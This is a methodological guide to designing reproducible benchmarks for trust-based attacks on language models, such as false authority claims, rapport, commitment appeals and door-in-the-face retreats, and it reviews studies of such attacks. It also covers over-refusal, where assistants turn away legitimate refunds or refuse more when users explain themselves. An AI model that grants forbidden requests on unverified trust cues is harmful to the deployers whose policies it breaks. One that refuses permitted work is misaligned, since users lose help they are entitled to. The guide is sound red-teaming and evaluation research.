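# How to Design Reproducible Benchmarks for Trust-Based Attacks on Language Models

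## What trust-based attacks are and what a benchmark of them reports

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, and companies that deploy these models usually add their own rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A trust-based attack is an attempt to make a model do what it would otherwise decline by giving it unverified reasons to trust whoever is asking. The trust cue is the part of the input that supplies the reason, such as a claimed rank or a friendly history. A benchmark for these attacks is a fixed set of requests, cues and scoring rules that different teams can use to measure how often the cues work and compare their results.

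The definition depends largely on the word "unverified". If a customer types that she is a supervisor, her claim is unverified even if it is true, because she has given the assistant nothing it can check. Signing in through a staff account would give it something to check. The definition also covers failed attempts, because a success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a trust-based attack. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, requires the sender to deliberately misrepresent something material in order to exploit a model's response to social cues. The definition does not depend on whether the model gives way. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, define a social engineering attack on an agent (a model that can act through software tools) as a dialogue of several turns, held over outside message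 channels, that aims at actions that cost money or leak sensitive information. That definition excludes a single message that persuades an assistant to give a late refund. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, use "staged trust attack" for a tool server that returns honest results up to a set number of calls and tampered ones afterwards. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), trust is a number that the experimenters set at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. *Bridging Human Deception to AI Exploitation* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, sorts overlapping techniques into psychological manipulation, social engineering and cognitive exploitation. Two results about "trust attacks" may therefore describe different things, so a benchmark has to state the definition it uses.

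### Five kinds of trust cue

The simplest trust-based attack is a false claim of authority, as when a customer says she is a shift supervisor and asks the assistant to accept a late return. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested five models with a user who said he had helped develop them. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The user then invited them to devise a test of his identity. Claude declined. ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could show only his knowledge, not his identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded his answers and accepted him as a developer. But Qwen and Mistral said, when asked, that this gave him no further access, and Llama still refused to reveal system secrets. Since a model can accept a claimed identity and still refuse a request, the number of identities accepted is a poor measure of how many requests are granted.

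Rapport takes longer to build, as when a customer chats with the assistant about gardening for a few messages, thanks it warmly and then asks it to waive a delivery fee. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) created rapport between pairs of models through small talk generated on the spot, prewritten friendly dialogues, and system prompts describing an existing relationship. All three made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments.

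In an appeal to shared identity, the writer presents herself as the assistant's peer without claiming any authority. For example, she might say that she also answers customers' questions for a living and ask the assistant to overlook an expired voucher, as one colleague would for another.

In an attack that uses a prior small commitment, the attacker first gets the model to agree to something minor and then cites that agreement to justify a further request. For example, a customer persuades the assistant to accept a return one day late and later cites that as a reason to accept another that is three weeks late. Boots tested this kind of appeal on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In both arms (the experimental conditions being compared), the model had agreed to help prepare a document and then received the same push to release it, but in one arm the message also cited the earlier agreement as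 a reason. The model requested a release that the user had not approved in 26 of 60 conversations without the appeal and 58 of 60 with it. A claim of authority made no observed difference in the same testbed, but the outcome had no room to change: in one test neither arm produced any failures, and in the other every unapproved case failed with or without the claim. Meincke and colleagues, whom Boots cites, had found that both kinds of appeal can raise compliance.

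The last kind is a false claim by another software agent. In Boots's illustration, an organisation asks its agent to draft an event brief but requires separate approval before publication. A second agent, which had offered to check the facts, says the brief is verified and calls for immediate publication. Even if the second agent is the service it claims to be, that doesn't show that the facts are correct or give permission to publish.

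Models may respond differently to different kinds of cue. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar, 2026) found that a note from a supposedly verified source endorsing a wrong answer overturned 45 to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. In three open models, internal interventions that sharply reduced this deference to sources had far smaller effects when aimed at agreement with the user. Kumar tested factual questions, which differ considerably from requests to break a rule, but the result is still a reason to report each kind of cue separately.

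### The boundary with string and encoding attacks

Other attacks work on the form of the text. An attacker may append a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader, or rewrite the request in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe attacks in general as transformations of a base prompt P into a new prompt P′, a description that fits both trust cues and suffixes. A trust cue differs from these other attacks because it offers a reason that a person could also understand and weigh. A supervisor's claim can be paraphrased and remain the same claim, which isn't true of a meaningless string, so a benchmark for trust-based attacks can vary a cue's wording to test whether the effect comes from the claim or from one particular phrasing.

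Attackers can combine social pressure with prompt injection, which is text planted in a message to look like instructions to the model. He et al. ran their tasks once with social pressure alone and once with both. On the Chinese tasks, adding prompt injection raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8% but lowered the rate against Opus-4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%. Scores from the combined condition alone would therefore have wrongly ranked Opus-4.6 as more resistant to social pressure than GPT-5.4.

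### One conversation, from prompt to score

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The policy in the system prompt lets the assistant refund purchases up to 30 days old and make an exception only when a manager has entered one in the order record. The testers write 40 requests for exceptions and add to each a claim that the writer is a supervisor, worded five different ways. Each wording has a matched control, a message of similar length, tone and setting without the claim. The testers sample two replies to every message because a model can answer the same text differently each time. That makes 40 × 5 × 2 = 400 conversations in the arm with the claim and 400 in the control arm.

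One of the 40 requests is for a refund on headphones that the customer bought 45 days ago. A tester combines it with the third wording of the supervisor claim and sends the message to the target model. The target model includes its system prompt and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, compares the reply with the policy and records 1 if the assistant granted the refund and 0 if it declined or offered only what the policy allows. The tester also sends the same request with the matched control, a statement of similar length in which the customer says the headphones were a gift.

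Chouldechova and colleagues write the target system as L with settings φ, which turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P; φ). The judge J assigns J(R; P) a value of 0 or 1. If the attacker gets one reply per attempt, the attack success rate of an arm is the sum of these values divided by the arm's 400 attempts. If the judge records 120 successes with the supervisor claim and 72 without it, the rates are 30% and 18%, and the cue effect, the difference between them, is 12 percentage points. Reporting only the 30% would overstate the claim's effect, because the assistant also grants many exceptions without it.

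Without the clause about the manager's entry, the assistant might reasonably treat a supervisor's word as sufficient, and a granted refund would not be evidence of a failure. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same precaution by ensuring that the policy given to the assistant explicitly prohibits what each attacker wants.

### Benchmarks that already exist

No published benchmark appears to be devoted entirely to trust manipulation, with the request held constant while each kind of cue is added or removed. *TACT-Bench* comes closest, and its setting resembles the invented shop. A retail support agent has a written policy and 33 tools, and serves a simulated customer who cannot see the policy and adapts to the agent's replies. In its TrustPrime tasks, the customer completes legitimate, unrelated business before beginning the attack. Averaged over six models, the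 failure rate was 56.3%, 17 points higher than in the tasks without that opening. An episode also counts as a failure when the agent resists the forbidden action but misses the authorised outcome, so this figure is not the attack success rate. The attacks mix urgency, claims of authority, supposed earlier approvals and other tactics, so the comparison can show the effect of the friendly history but not of each tactic. He and colleagues likewise combine tactics within each of their 320 tasks. Boots does isolate single cues, but only two of them and on one small model. Among related benchmarks, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) measures how much authority agents assign to other agents' output, while *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) and *AgentPhishing* (2026) cover web and email agents.

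### Recomputing, rerunning and replicating

A result can be reproducible in several senses. The most modest is recomputation, which means running the scoring code on the saved conversations and getting the published figures. For the invented shop, this means getting 30% and 18% again from the 800 stored replies, without contacting the model. Recomputation can still fail. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which audits benchmark scores from saved records of this kind, reports results that the benchmark's own grader scored at zero when rerun on the saved output.

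A rerun sends the same 800 messages to the same target model and collects new replies. The rates might come out at 28% and 19% through chance alone, or differ much more if the provider has altered the model since the first run. Boots reduced both risks by naming the exact model revision and having the model always choose the most probable next token.

Replication with new materials is more demanding. Another team writes its own 40 requests and its own supervisor claims, perhaps for a library or a hotel, and checks whether the claim still raises the success rate. Boots provides a small example within one study. The appeal to an earlier agreement raised unauthorised requests in both of his tasks, from 56.7% to 100% in one and from 30.0% to 93.3% in the other. Raw success rates are less consistent across materials. When He and colleagues wrote separate Chinese and English tasks, the rate rose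 from 18.1% to 43.1% between the two sets for GPT-5.4 but fell from 52.5% to 38.8% for Gemini-3.1. Who wrote the tasks made an even larger difference. Against Qwen3-8B, tasks written by people succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best set written by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time, a gap that rerunning either set alone would not reveal.

A result can pass all of these tests and still lack validity, which is the extent to which a measurement captures what it claims to capture. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone can apply this criterion and get the same result, but it has no bearing on safety. Measures of trust can be invalid in subtler ways. Buyl and colleagues gave models a standard psychological questionnaire about their trust in a partner and also measured how readily the partner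 could persuade them. The questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strongly negative correlation with persuadability, so a benchmark built on the questionnaire could produce consistent results and still mislead readers about which models are easy to persuade. In the invented shop, a judge that recorded a success whenever the reply addressed the customer as a supervisor would be just as consistent, but it would miss every refund that the assistant granted without using the title.

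## Deciding what the benchmark measures

Testers have to infer a language model's trust in a customer from what the model does. It may say that it trusts her, accept her claim about her job, change its answer when she disagrees, or give her a refund. Any of these could serve as the measure of trust, and each needs its own prompts, control and judge. A team that writes its prompts before choosing a measure will measure whichever behavior the prompts happen to produce. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of attacks often do this, moving quickly from a loose notion such as "safety" to sets of prompts and reported success rates. The choice matters a great deal for trust because different measures of trust give conflicting results.

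### Stated trust and trusting behaviour

To compare measures of trust, Buyl and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other. One copy, the trustee, tried to gain the trust of the other, the trustor, whose responses they measured. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and collected all the replies in July 2025.

Their three ways of building trust came in 24 variants in total. To generate rapport, the trustee made small talk for three turns under one of eight system prompts, most of which specified a method, such as paying compliments or offering help. For the prewritten context, the researchers placed one of six scripted dialogues in the trustor's history, such as a chat between two podcast partners, as if the trustor had taken part. They also wrote five system prompts for the trustor, four of which described an existing relationship such as a long collaboration,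 and ran each with and without generated rapport.

The three measures covered both what the trustor said about its trust and how it acted. The questionnaire had 18 questions about dependability, faith and predictability, taken from a scale that psychologists use for partners in close relationships. The investment games let the trustor hand over money or cooperate, in 12 formats with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. The persuasion measure used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between political figures. The trustee challenged the trustor's usual answer, and the researchers recorded whether the answer changed.

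A challenge written after friendly small talk might persuade a model because it makes a better argument, not because of the rapport. To rule this out, Buyl and colleagues generated one challenge for each question and model in a conversation without any rapport, then used the same text in every arm. They reported all scores as increases over a control with no earlier dialogue and no system prompt. On the yes-or-no questions, the challenge alone changed between 36.3% and 77.6% of answers, depending on the model. Trust-building can therefore add at most 22.4 percentage points for the most easily persuaded model and 63.7 for the least.

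The measures disagree most clearly for DeepSeek-V3. Generated rapport made it especially easy to persuade, and trust-building made it invest less when the stakes in the investment games were high. But its questionnaire answers hardly changed, so a tester who relied on them would have concluded that rapport had no effect. Across the three models, generated rapport combined with a trusting system prompt increased persuasion the most and investment the least.

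The researchers then ranked the variants by their average effect on each measure and compared the rankings. Measures of the same type produced very similar rankings, so a variant that worked well on one persuasion task tended to work well on the other. The low or strongly negative correlations appeared only between measures of different types.

The methods of building trust that most improve questionnaire answers are not reliably the ones that most increase persuasion. This finding doesn't show whether models that report more trust are easier or harder to persuade, because the researchers averaged over the models before computing the correlations. Three models would also be too few to settle that question.

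Even for the methods, 24 variants is a small sample. If the variants were independent, a rank correlation would have to be above about 0.4 or below about -0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, so a low correlation would not rule out a moderate relationship. But the variants are not independent, because they come in families that share ingredients. If the five variants that combine rapport with a system prompt all do well on persuasion and badly on investment, they alone could lower the overall correlation.

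The models are also old, and each was tested only in conversation with a copy of itself. A model that changes its position on a contentious question breaks no rule, so persuadability is itself only a proxy for what a benchmark of trust-based attacks needs to measure.

Other evidence counts against relying on models' self-reports. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' accounts of how they would behave with their measured behaviour. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. The research it reviews is mixed, with some studies finding that stated preferences do predict behaviour in particular settings. A benchmark can therefore keep a questionnaire as a secondary measure, but its main outcome should be the action the attacker wants, which in the invented shop is an unauthorised refund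 or other exception.

### The threat model

"The assistant grants an unauthorised exception" is still too vague to measure, because it leaves open which requests count and what the customer can do. Chouldechova and colleagues settle such questions with a probabilistic threat model, written (s, 𝒟, C). The success criterion s scores each reply 1 or 0. The goal distribution 𝒟 is the population of requests the result is meant to describe. The conditions C cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

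For the shop, s is 1 if the reply grants, or commits the shop to, an exception that the order record does not authorise. The testers have to decide borderline cases in advance. They might count store credit for the full price as a success for the attack and an offer to pass the request to a manager as a failure. The value of s is the verdict that an ideal expert on the policy would give. The judge J only approximates that verdict, and J's errors can shift the reported rate.

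The distribution 𝒟 might be all the requests for exceptions that customers of a medium-sized online shop send in a year. The 40 requests in the benchmark are then a sample from 𝒟. If the testers made up all 40, the sample comes instead from the requests testers think of, and they should limit their conclusions to requests of that kind.

Under C, the attacker writes a single message through the customer chat. She can claim anything, but she cannot sign in as staff, read the system prompt or edit the order record, and she has not tried her message on the assistant beforehand. Her attempt budget is one reply, because extra replies alone would raise the success rate.

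Together these choices define the estimand, the quantity in the world that the reported rate estimates. For one request and one reply, Chouldechova and colleagues write it as

α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from 𝒟,

where L is the target system and P the request. A benchmark of trust cues needs two such probabilities. Let c(P) be the request with the supervisor claim added and m(P) the same request with the matched control. The cue effect then estimates

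Δ = Pr[s(L(c(P)); P) = 1] − Pr[s(L(m(P)); P) = 1].

The shop's cue effect of 12 percentage points estimates Δ. The shop's testers use five wordings of the supervisor's claim, so c also stands for a larger population of possible claims.

### When two rates can be compared

Suppose a second team reports a success rate of 45% for its own support assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison with the shop's 30%. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands would support the claim the team wants to make. In their medical example, 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the difference means little because the first figure covers two years and the second three. A larger sample would not help, because the two figures would still measure survival over different periods.

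Attack benchmarks can fail this requirement in less obvious ways. The second team may have let its customer argue for ten turns, or given its assistant no written policy. Comparisons within a single benchmark can also fail. If the shop's assistant grants 50% of voucher requests and 20% of refund requests, it may be weaker on vouchers, or the testers may have written easier voucher requests. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when both sets of requests reflect what users send, because the difference then describes the system's behaviour in ordinary use.

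The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate must accurately measure its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark whose 160 "harmful" prompts were each supposed to break a provider's usage policy. They checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that compliance would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Many of the prompts only asked whether the model could do something. In the shop example, a customer might similarly ask whether supervisors can ever get late refunds. An accurate answer breaks no policy, so a benchmark that counted it as a success would overstate the attack's effect.

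Using identical procedures doesn't guarantee validity. If a developer has trained a new model on the benchmark's prompts, the same test no longer measures the same thing. A benchmark can also use different procedures to measure the same thing. Testing a shop with a 14-day refund limit requires different requests and a different scoring rule from testing one with a 30-day limit, but both tests can apply the same definition of an unauthorised exception.

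### Which sentences count as a trust cue

Besides claiming to be trustworthy, customers explain what went wrong, say thank you, threaten to complain and quote the policy. If these turn up more often in the attack arm than in the control arm, the measured cue effect includes their effects too, so the testers need rules for labelling each part of a message.

The definitions in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) are a useful starting point. The paper studies pairs of agents in which one tries to steer the other, for example when the author of some code wants a reviewer to approve it despite a security flaw. It distinguishes persuasion, which works through information, arguments or framing, from deception, which introduces false premises, and coercion, which threatens or imposes negative consequences. Human annotators were told not to count ordinary politeness, plain factual argument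 or accurate citation of rules or evidence as persuasion, and to label threats as coercion.

Their persuasion category still covers more than trust cues. It includes scarcity, for instance, which gives the target a reason to hurry but not to trust anyone. For the shop, the test is whether a sentence gives the assistant a reason to trust the customer herself or a reason to grant this particular request. The table applies this test to invented messages.

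| What the customer writes | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She is a shift supervisor | Trust cue (authority) | It asks the assistant to rely on a rank it cannot check |
| She answers customers for a living too | Trust cue (shared identity) | It presents her as a colleague |
| A courier strike delayed her return | Plain argument | It concerns the merits of the request |
| She thanks the assistant for its time | Courtesy | It is ordinary politeness |
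| She will file a complaint if it refuses | Threat | It attaches a cost to refusal |
| A manager can enter exceptions in the record | Accurate citation | The assistant can find the rule in its own policy |
| The policy lets supervisors approve refunds by chat | False claim about the rules | The written policy contradicts it |

Rapport is harder to separate from courtesy. One sentence of thanks is courtesy, and several messages about gardening before the request are rapport, but the testers have to decide where between them rapport begins. They could, for example, label a conversation as rapport once it contains a full exchange unrelated to the order.

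A benchmark should label whether a claim is true separately from the kind of cue it uses. Under the rules of Smith and colleagues, a false claim of authority can count as both deception and an appeal to authority. An annotator who sees only the message cannot tell whether the claim is true, so the testers should label the kind of cue from the text and take the claim's truth from the scenario's records.

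Testers also have to label what the attacker wrote, which may differ from what they told it to write. Smith and colleagues instructed some agents to persuade without making anything up, yet 57% of the resulting transcripts in their three review settings contained a false claim, against 3.5% in the baseline. Instructing an agent to persuade raised approvals by 18.9 percentage points, and the estimate fell slightly, to 17.7 points, when the researchers kept only the conversations with a genuine attempt and no breach of the instructions. For coercion, the same restriction raised the estimate from 5.7 to 15.0 points, partly because one attacking model refused most of its coercion assignments.

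The effect of giving an instruction and the effect measured on filtered conversations are different estimands. The first includes refusals and improvised lies, while the second depends on which conversations pass the filter. The shop's testers avoid this problem by writing and labelling every message before they send it. Designers who use a model to play the customer cannot avoid it, so they have to state which effect they report.

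People can disagree about labels even when the rules are detailed. Smith and colleagues asked 247 people to check the automatic labels on 300 transcripts. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent had made a threat, annotators agreed with the automatic scorer 75% of the time but with each other only 68% of the time (kappa = 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They rejected about a third of the labels for commitment and for social engineering, which includes appeals to shared identity, compared with about a fifth for most other techniques. Commitment and shared identity, two of the five kinds of trust cue, are therefore among the hardest to label consistently.

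The researchers read 48 of the disagreements and traced 12 to clear errors by the scorer and almost all the rest to ambiguity in the rules. The scorer had followed its worked examples, which were somewhat broader than the definitions. For example, it labelled a message as an appeal to commitment when the attacker only reminded the reviewer of an earlier decision, although the definition requires the attacker to have first obtained a small, harmless agreement. The same doubt would arise in the shop if a customer pointed out that the assistant had already confirmed her purchase date. The testers can settle it by adding that case to their examples and having two people independently label a sample of messages before the first run.

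### When the assistant should say yes

An assistant that refuses every exception would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of attacks. It would also be useless to the shop, where managers do approve late refunds. Developers who optimise for such a benchmark may well produce such an assistant. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting it when they should.

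A trust cue can make a model less helpful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added unverifiable claims of authority to harmless prompts and found that four small open models refused significantly more often. A professional who explains why she is asking could therefore get less help than someone who gives no explanation. A benchmark that contains only forbidden requests would count the extra refusals as good resistance.

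The benchmark therefore needs both genuine supervisors and impostors, and the assistant must have some way to tell them apart. Without one, a supervisor and an impostor who wrote the same message would give the assistant identical input, and it would grant both requests at the same rate, g. It would be right in a share g of the genuine cases and 1 − g of the impostor cases, which averages 50% for any g. The test could measure how readily the assistant grants requests, but not how well it judges whom to believe.

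The shop's order record solves this problem, because customers cannot write to it. The testers can independently vary whether the message contains the supervisor claim and whether the record contains a manager's exception for that order. The right reply depends only on the record. A real supervisor with no exception on file should still get a refusal, since the policy doesn't let her approve refunds by chat. When the record has no exception, the attack's success is measured by how much the claim increases refunds. When there is an exception, the claim should make no difference, and a fall in refunds would show that the assistant had become suspicious of legitimate staff.

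*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that carry out routine tasks, such as restarting a test server. It compares a task with no claim, a supervisor's approval marked as unverified, the same approval after the marker has been lost, and a verified approval. The lost-marker condition is worth copying wherever one agent passes messages to another. In a larger version of the shop, for example, an agent that summarises incoming messages might report that a supervisor has approved a refund without mentioning that nobody had checked the approval.

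The report should cover both unauthorised and authorised requests, as invented results for two assistants show. Assistant A grants 30% of the unauthorised requests and 95% of the authorised ones. Assistant B grants 2% and 10%. B has a much lower attack success rate, but it also turns away nine out of ten customers whose refunds a manager has approved. Averaged over the two kinds of request, the share of correct decisions is 82.5% for A and 54% for B, which is only slightly better than chance. This average gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which may not suit a shop that loses much more from a wrongful refund than from an annoyed customer, so the benchmark should publish the two rates separately.

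Refusals need labels that reflect this difference. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, separates over-refusal from refusal that a policy or approval requirement justifies. It uses a model as judge only when fixed checks of policy and authorisation are inconclusive. In the shop, the order record is enough to label most refusals. Refusing to refund the 45-day-old headphones is justified if the record shows no exception, and an over-refusal if a manager has entered one.

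## Building control conditions that isolate the trust cue

In the invented shop, the 12-point gap between the supervisor claim (30%) and its matched control (18%) is the effect of the claim only if nothing else changed. Adding a claim also makes the message longer and may change its tone. If the attack takes several turns, the assistant has also read its own earlier replies by the time the request arrives. Testers need control arms to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the cue.

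### What each control rules out

The cold control is the request alone. It measures how often the assistant gives in to someone who simply asks, which rules out the explanation that it would have granted the same refunds without the attack. Comparing an attack with the cold control shows how much the whole attack gains, but not which part of it was responsible.

A matched control rules out effects of length, tone and setting, but it is difficult to write because any sentence that replaces the cue adds its own meaning. For example, the shop customer's remark that the headphones were a gift might make the assistant more sympathetic. If she said instead that she had no connection with the shop, the control would deny the cue rather than omit it.

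A cold arm can reveal such problems. If the shop's cold rate were 26%, the supervisor claim would add only 4 percentage points to a plain request, although it adds 12 to the matched control. Perhaps any extra sentence lowers the rate and the claim more than offsets that, or perhaps the mention of a gift lowers it. A second matched control with a different sentence would help the testers decide between these explanations.

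For attacks that build up over several messages, testers also need an arm with a harmless earlier exchange. The customer might ask what return postage costs, get an answer and then request the refund. This arm shows whether an earlier exchange changes the assistant's decision even when it gives the assistant no reason to trust the customer.

Some attacks begin only after the assistant has refused a request. To test whether a recent refusal is enough to change the next answer, the benchmark can include a control arm in which the assistant first declines something unrelated to the refund.

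### Matched controls in the Wharton study

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used matched controls on a large scale. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote messages that used the principle and controls of similar length, tone and context that did not. The three models, six requests, seven principles and two conditions made 252 combinations, and the researchers ran 500 conversations for each, 126,000 in all.

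Compliance, which included partial help, was 35.3% in the control arms and 51.3% with a persuasion principle. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The table gives the pooled rates for each principle. Its last column compares the persuasive message with the bare request, which the researchers used as the control for commitment.

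| Principle | Control | With the principle | Effect against its control | Difference from the bare request (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: an eminent person asks | 25% | 35% | +10 | −12 |
| Commitment: the model has already granted an easier request | 47% | 83% | +36 | +36 |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 19% | 26% | +7 | −21 |
| Reciprocity: the user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | +7 | −16 |
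| Scarcity: time is short | 54% | 63% | +9 | +16 |
| Social proof: other people do the same | 57% | 76% | +19 | +29 |
| Unity: a family member asks | 23% | 45% | +22 | −2 |

Four of the seven principles produced less compliance than the bare request. The liking messages got help 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the bare request. The liking control got help 19% of the time, so the material common to both liking arms apparently lowered compliance by 28 points, and the praise raised it by 7. In their published examples, Meincke and colleagues told the model in both liking arms that it was a chemistry student. That role can't fully explain the drop, because the social proof control also used it and reached 57%.

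The matched comparisons still show what each principle adds within a particular setting, which a comparison with the bare request cannot. But they don't establish whether the attack is more dangerous than the bare request, so a benchmark should report both comparisons.

The controls also affect what each principle's result means. In the unity example, the person asking is either the model's sister or a woman it has never seen before. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, reports that replacing the stranger with the sister raised Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one of the substances. But the control emphasises that the woman is a stranger, so the difference may combine a gain from kinship with a loss from unfamiliarity. A third arm, in which a woman asks and the message doesn't mention any relationship, would separate the two effects. The authority control has the same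 problem, since a stranger asks there too.

In the reciprocity example, the user supplies notes in both arms, but has copied them out by hand in one and photographed them in the other. The 7-point effect therefore reflects the extra work behind the favour, not the presence of a favour. The social proof control includes the statement that the topic is common in university courses, so it contains some of the cue it is meant to lack.

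A control can match the trust message more closely by keeping the recommendation and changing only its source. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), two of the researchers said that models were more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. The shop's testers could similarly compare a supervisor at this shop with a supervisor at an unrelated company, who has the same title but no authority over the shop's refunds.

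### What the commitment result combines

Commitment had the largest effect in the Wharton study and the least closely matched control. In the treated arm, the model had already helped with an easier, related request, while the control arm had no earlier turn. The 36-point effect therefore combines the model's earlier agreement with the presence of any earlier exchange, a related topic and a detailed answer to imitate. The average effect is 16 points across all seven principles, but about 12 points without commitment.

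*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes the Wharton study as preregistered and breaks its commitment result down by model. Compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5. The smaller gain doesn't show that Haiku was more resistant, because for the three models to average 47% in the control arm, Haiku must already have complied about 82% of the time (3 × 47 − 32.7 − 26.2), leaving room for a rise of only 18 points.

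Other experiments suggest better controls. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) gave both arms of an earlier reciprocity test the same opening exchange. Both arms of Boots's commitment test contained the agreement, so the test isolates the effect of appealing to it but can't show what effect the agreement has when nobody mentions it. To measure both effects, a benchmark needs one arm with a harmless exchange, one with an agreement that the customer never mentions, and one in which she cites the agreement.

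### Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment

In the door-in-the-face technique, a requester makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original field experiment (Cialdini et al., 1975), 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Retreating to a smaller request isn't strictly a trust cue, because it gives nobody a reason to trust the requester. But it creates the same control problem as rapport or an earlier agreement, because the treatment is what happened before the target request.

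Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, using 60 requests for negative opinions about a class of institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. In the larger version of each request, Jordan asked the model to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

All four arms ended with the same small request, word for word. In the cold arm, it was the whole conversation. In the retreat arm, it followed the larger version of that request and the model's own reply. In the warm-up arm, it followed a neutral factual question about the same class of institution. In the unrelated-refusal arm, it followed the larger version of a request on another subject. Each request was repeated ten times, so each model had 600 conversations per arm.

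Opus 5 complied with the small request 29.3% of the time when asked cold and 65.8% of the time after the larger request, a rise of 36.5 percentage points (95% interval 28.2 to 45.0). Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, a drop of 23.0 points (15.2 to 31.5). Compliance also rose for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and fell by about 16 points each for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not significant.

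The losses may have occurred because some models recognised the tactic. The Wharton researchers told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect that someone is trying to persuade them. Jordan found no mention of any persuasion tactic in the 5,400 replies from the retreat arm, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a model can recognise a tactic without mentioning it in its reply. Meincke and colleagues found mentions of persuasion tactics in the reasoning that models produced before answering.

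### How the choice of baseline changes the conclusion

The harmless warm-up question lowered compliance on all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 points, with a pooled fall of 17.8 points. It is therefore a poor stand-in for asking directly. If A is the cold rate, B the rate after the refused larger request and C the rate after the warm-up, then

B − C = (B − A) − (C − A).

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the retreat lowered compliance by 15.5 points from the cold rate, and the warm-up lowered it by 17.8. Measured against the warm-up, the retreat has an effect of −15.5 + 17.8 = +2.3 points, so an attack that lowered compliance appears to have raised it slightly. The table shows the same calculation for Opus 5 and the five models on which the conclusion changes.

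| Model | Cold (A) | Warm-up (C) | Retreat (B) | Retreat minus cold | Retreat minus warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | +39.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | +8.3 |

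The retreat raises compliance on all nine models, by 22.4 points on average, when the warm-up is the baseline. Against the cold baseline, the average gain is 4.6 points and four of the nine estimates are negative. A study with only the warm-up and retreat arms could have reported that the technique works on every model tested.

Jordan concludes that experiments with a sequence of requests should use the cold request as the baseline, which is the right choice for estimating what an attacker gains. The warm-up comparison tests only whether a refused larger request does more than a harmless question in the same position. It does, but on several models the harmless question had lowered the compliance rate so far that even a first turn that hurt the attacker's chances would look like an improvement.

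Testers can't measure the warm-up's effect once and subtract it from later experiments, because the effect can change with the requests. When Jordan repeated the comparison on requests from public benchmarks, the warm-up made no difference or slightly raised compliance. This also makes the Wharton commitment result hard to interpret. All three Wharton models were among Jordan's nine, and all three complied less after the warm-up in the original comparison. If they reacted the same way to requests about regulated substances, the agreement itself would have raised compliance by more than 36 points, but the benchmark result gives no assurance that they did.

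Testers also have to run a new cold arm alongside the other arms. For the benchmark test, Jordan chose requests that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered in a screening round. Compliance was 42.3% in that round and 23.1% when the same requests ran again in the cold arm. A tester who used the screening figure as the baseline would have measured a drop in compliance of about 19 points from an attack that had no effect.

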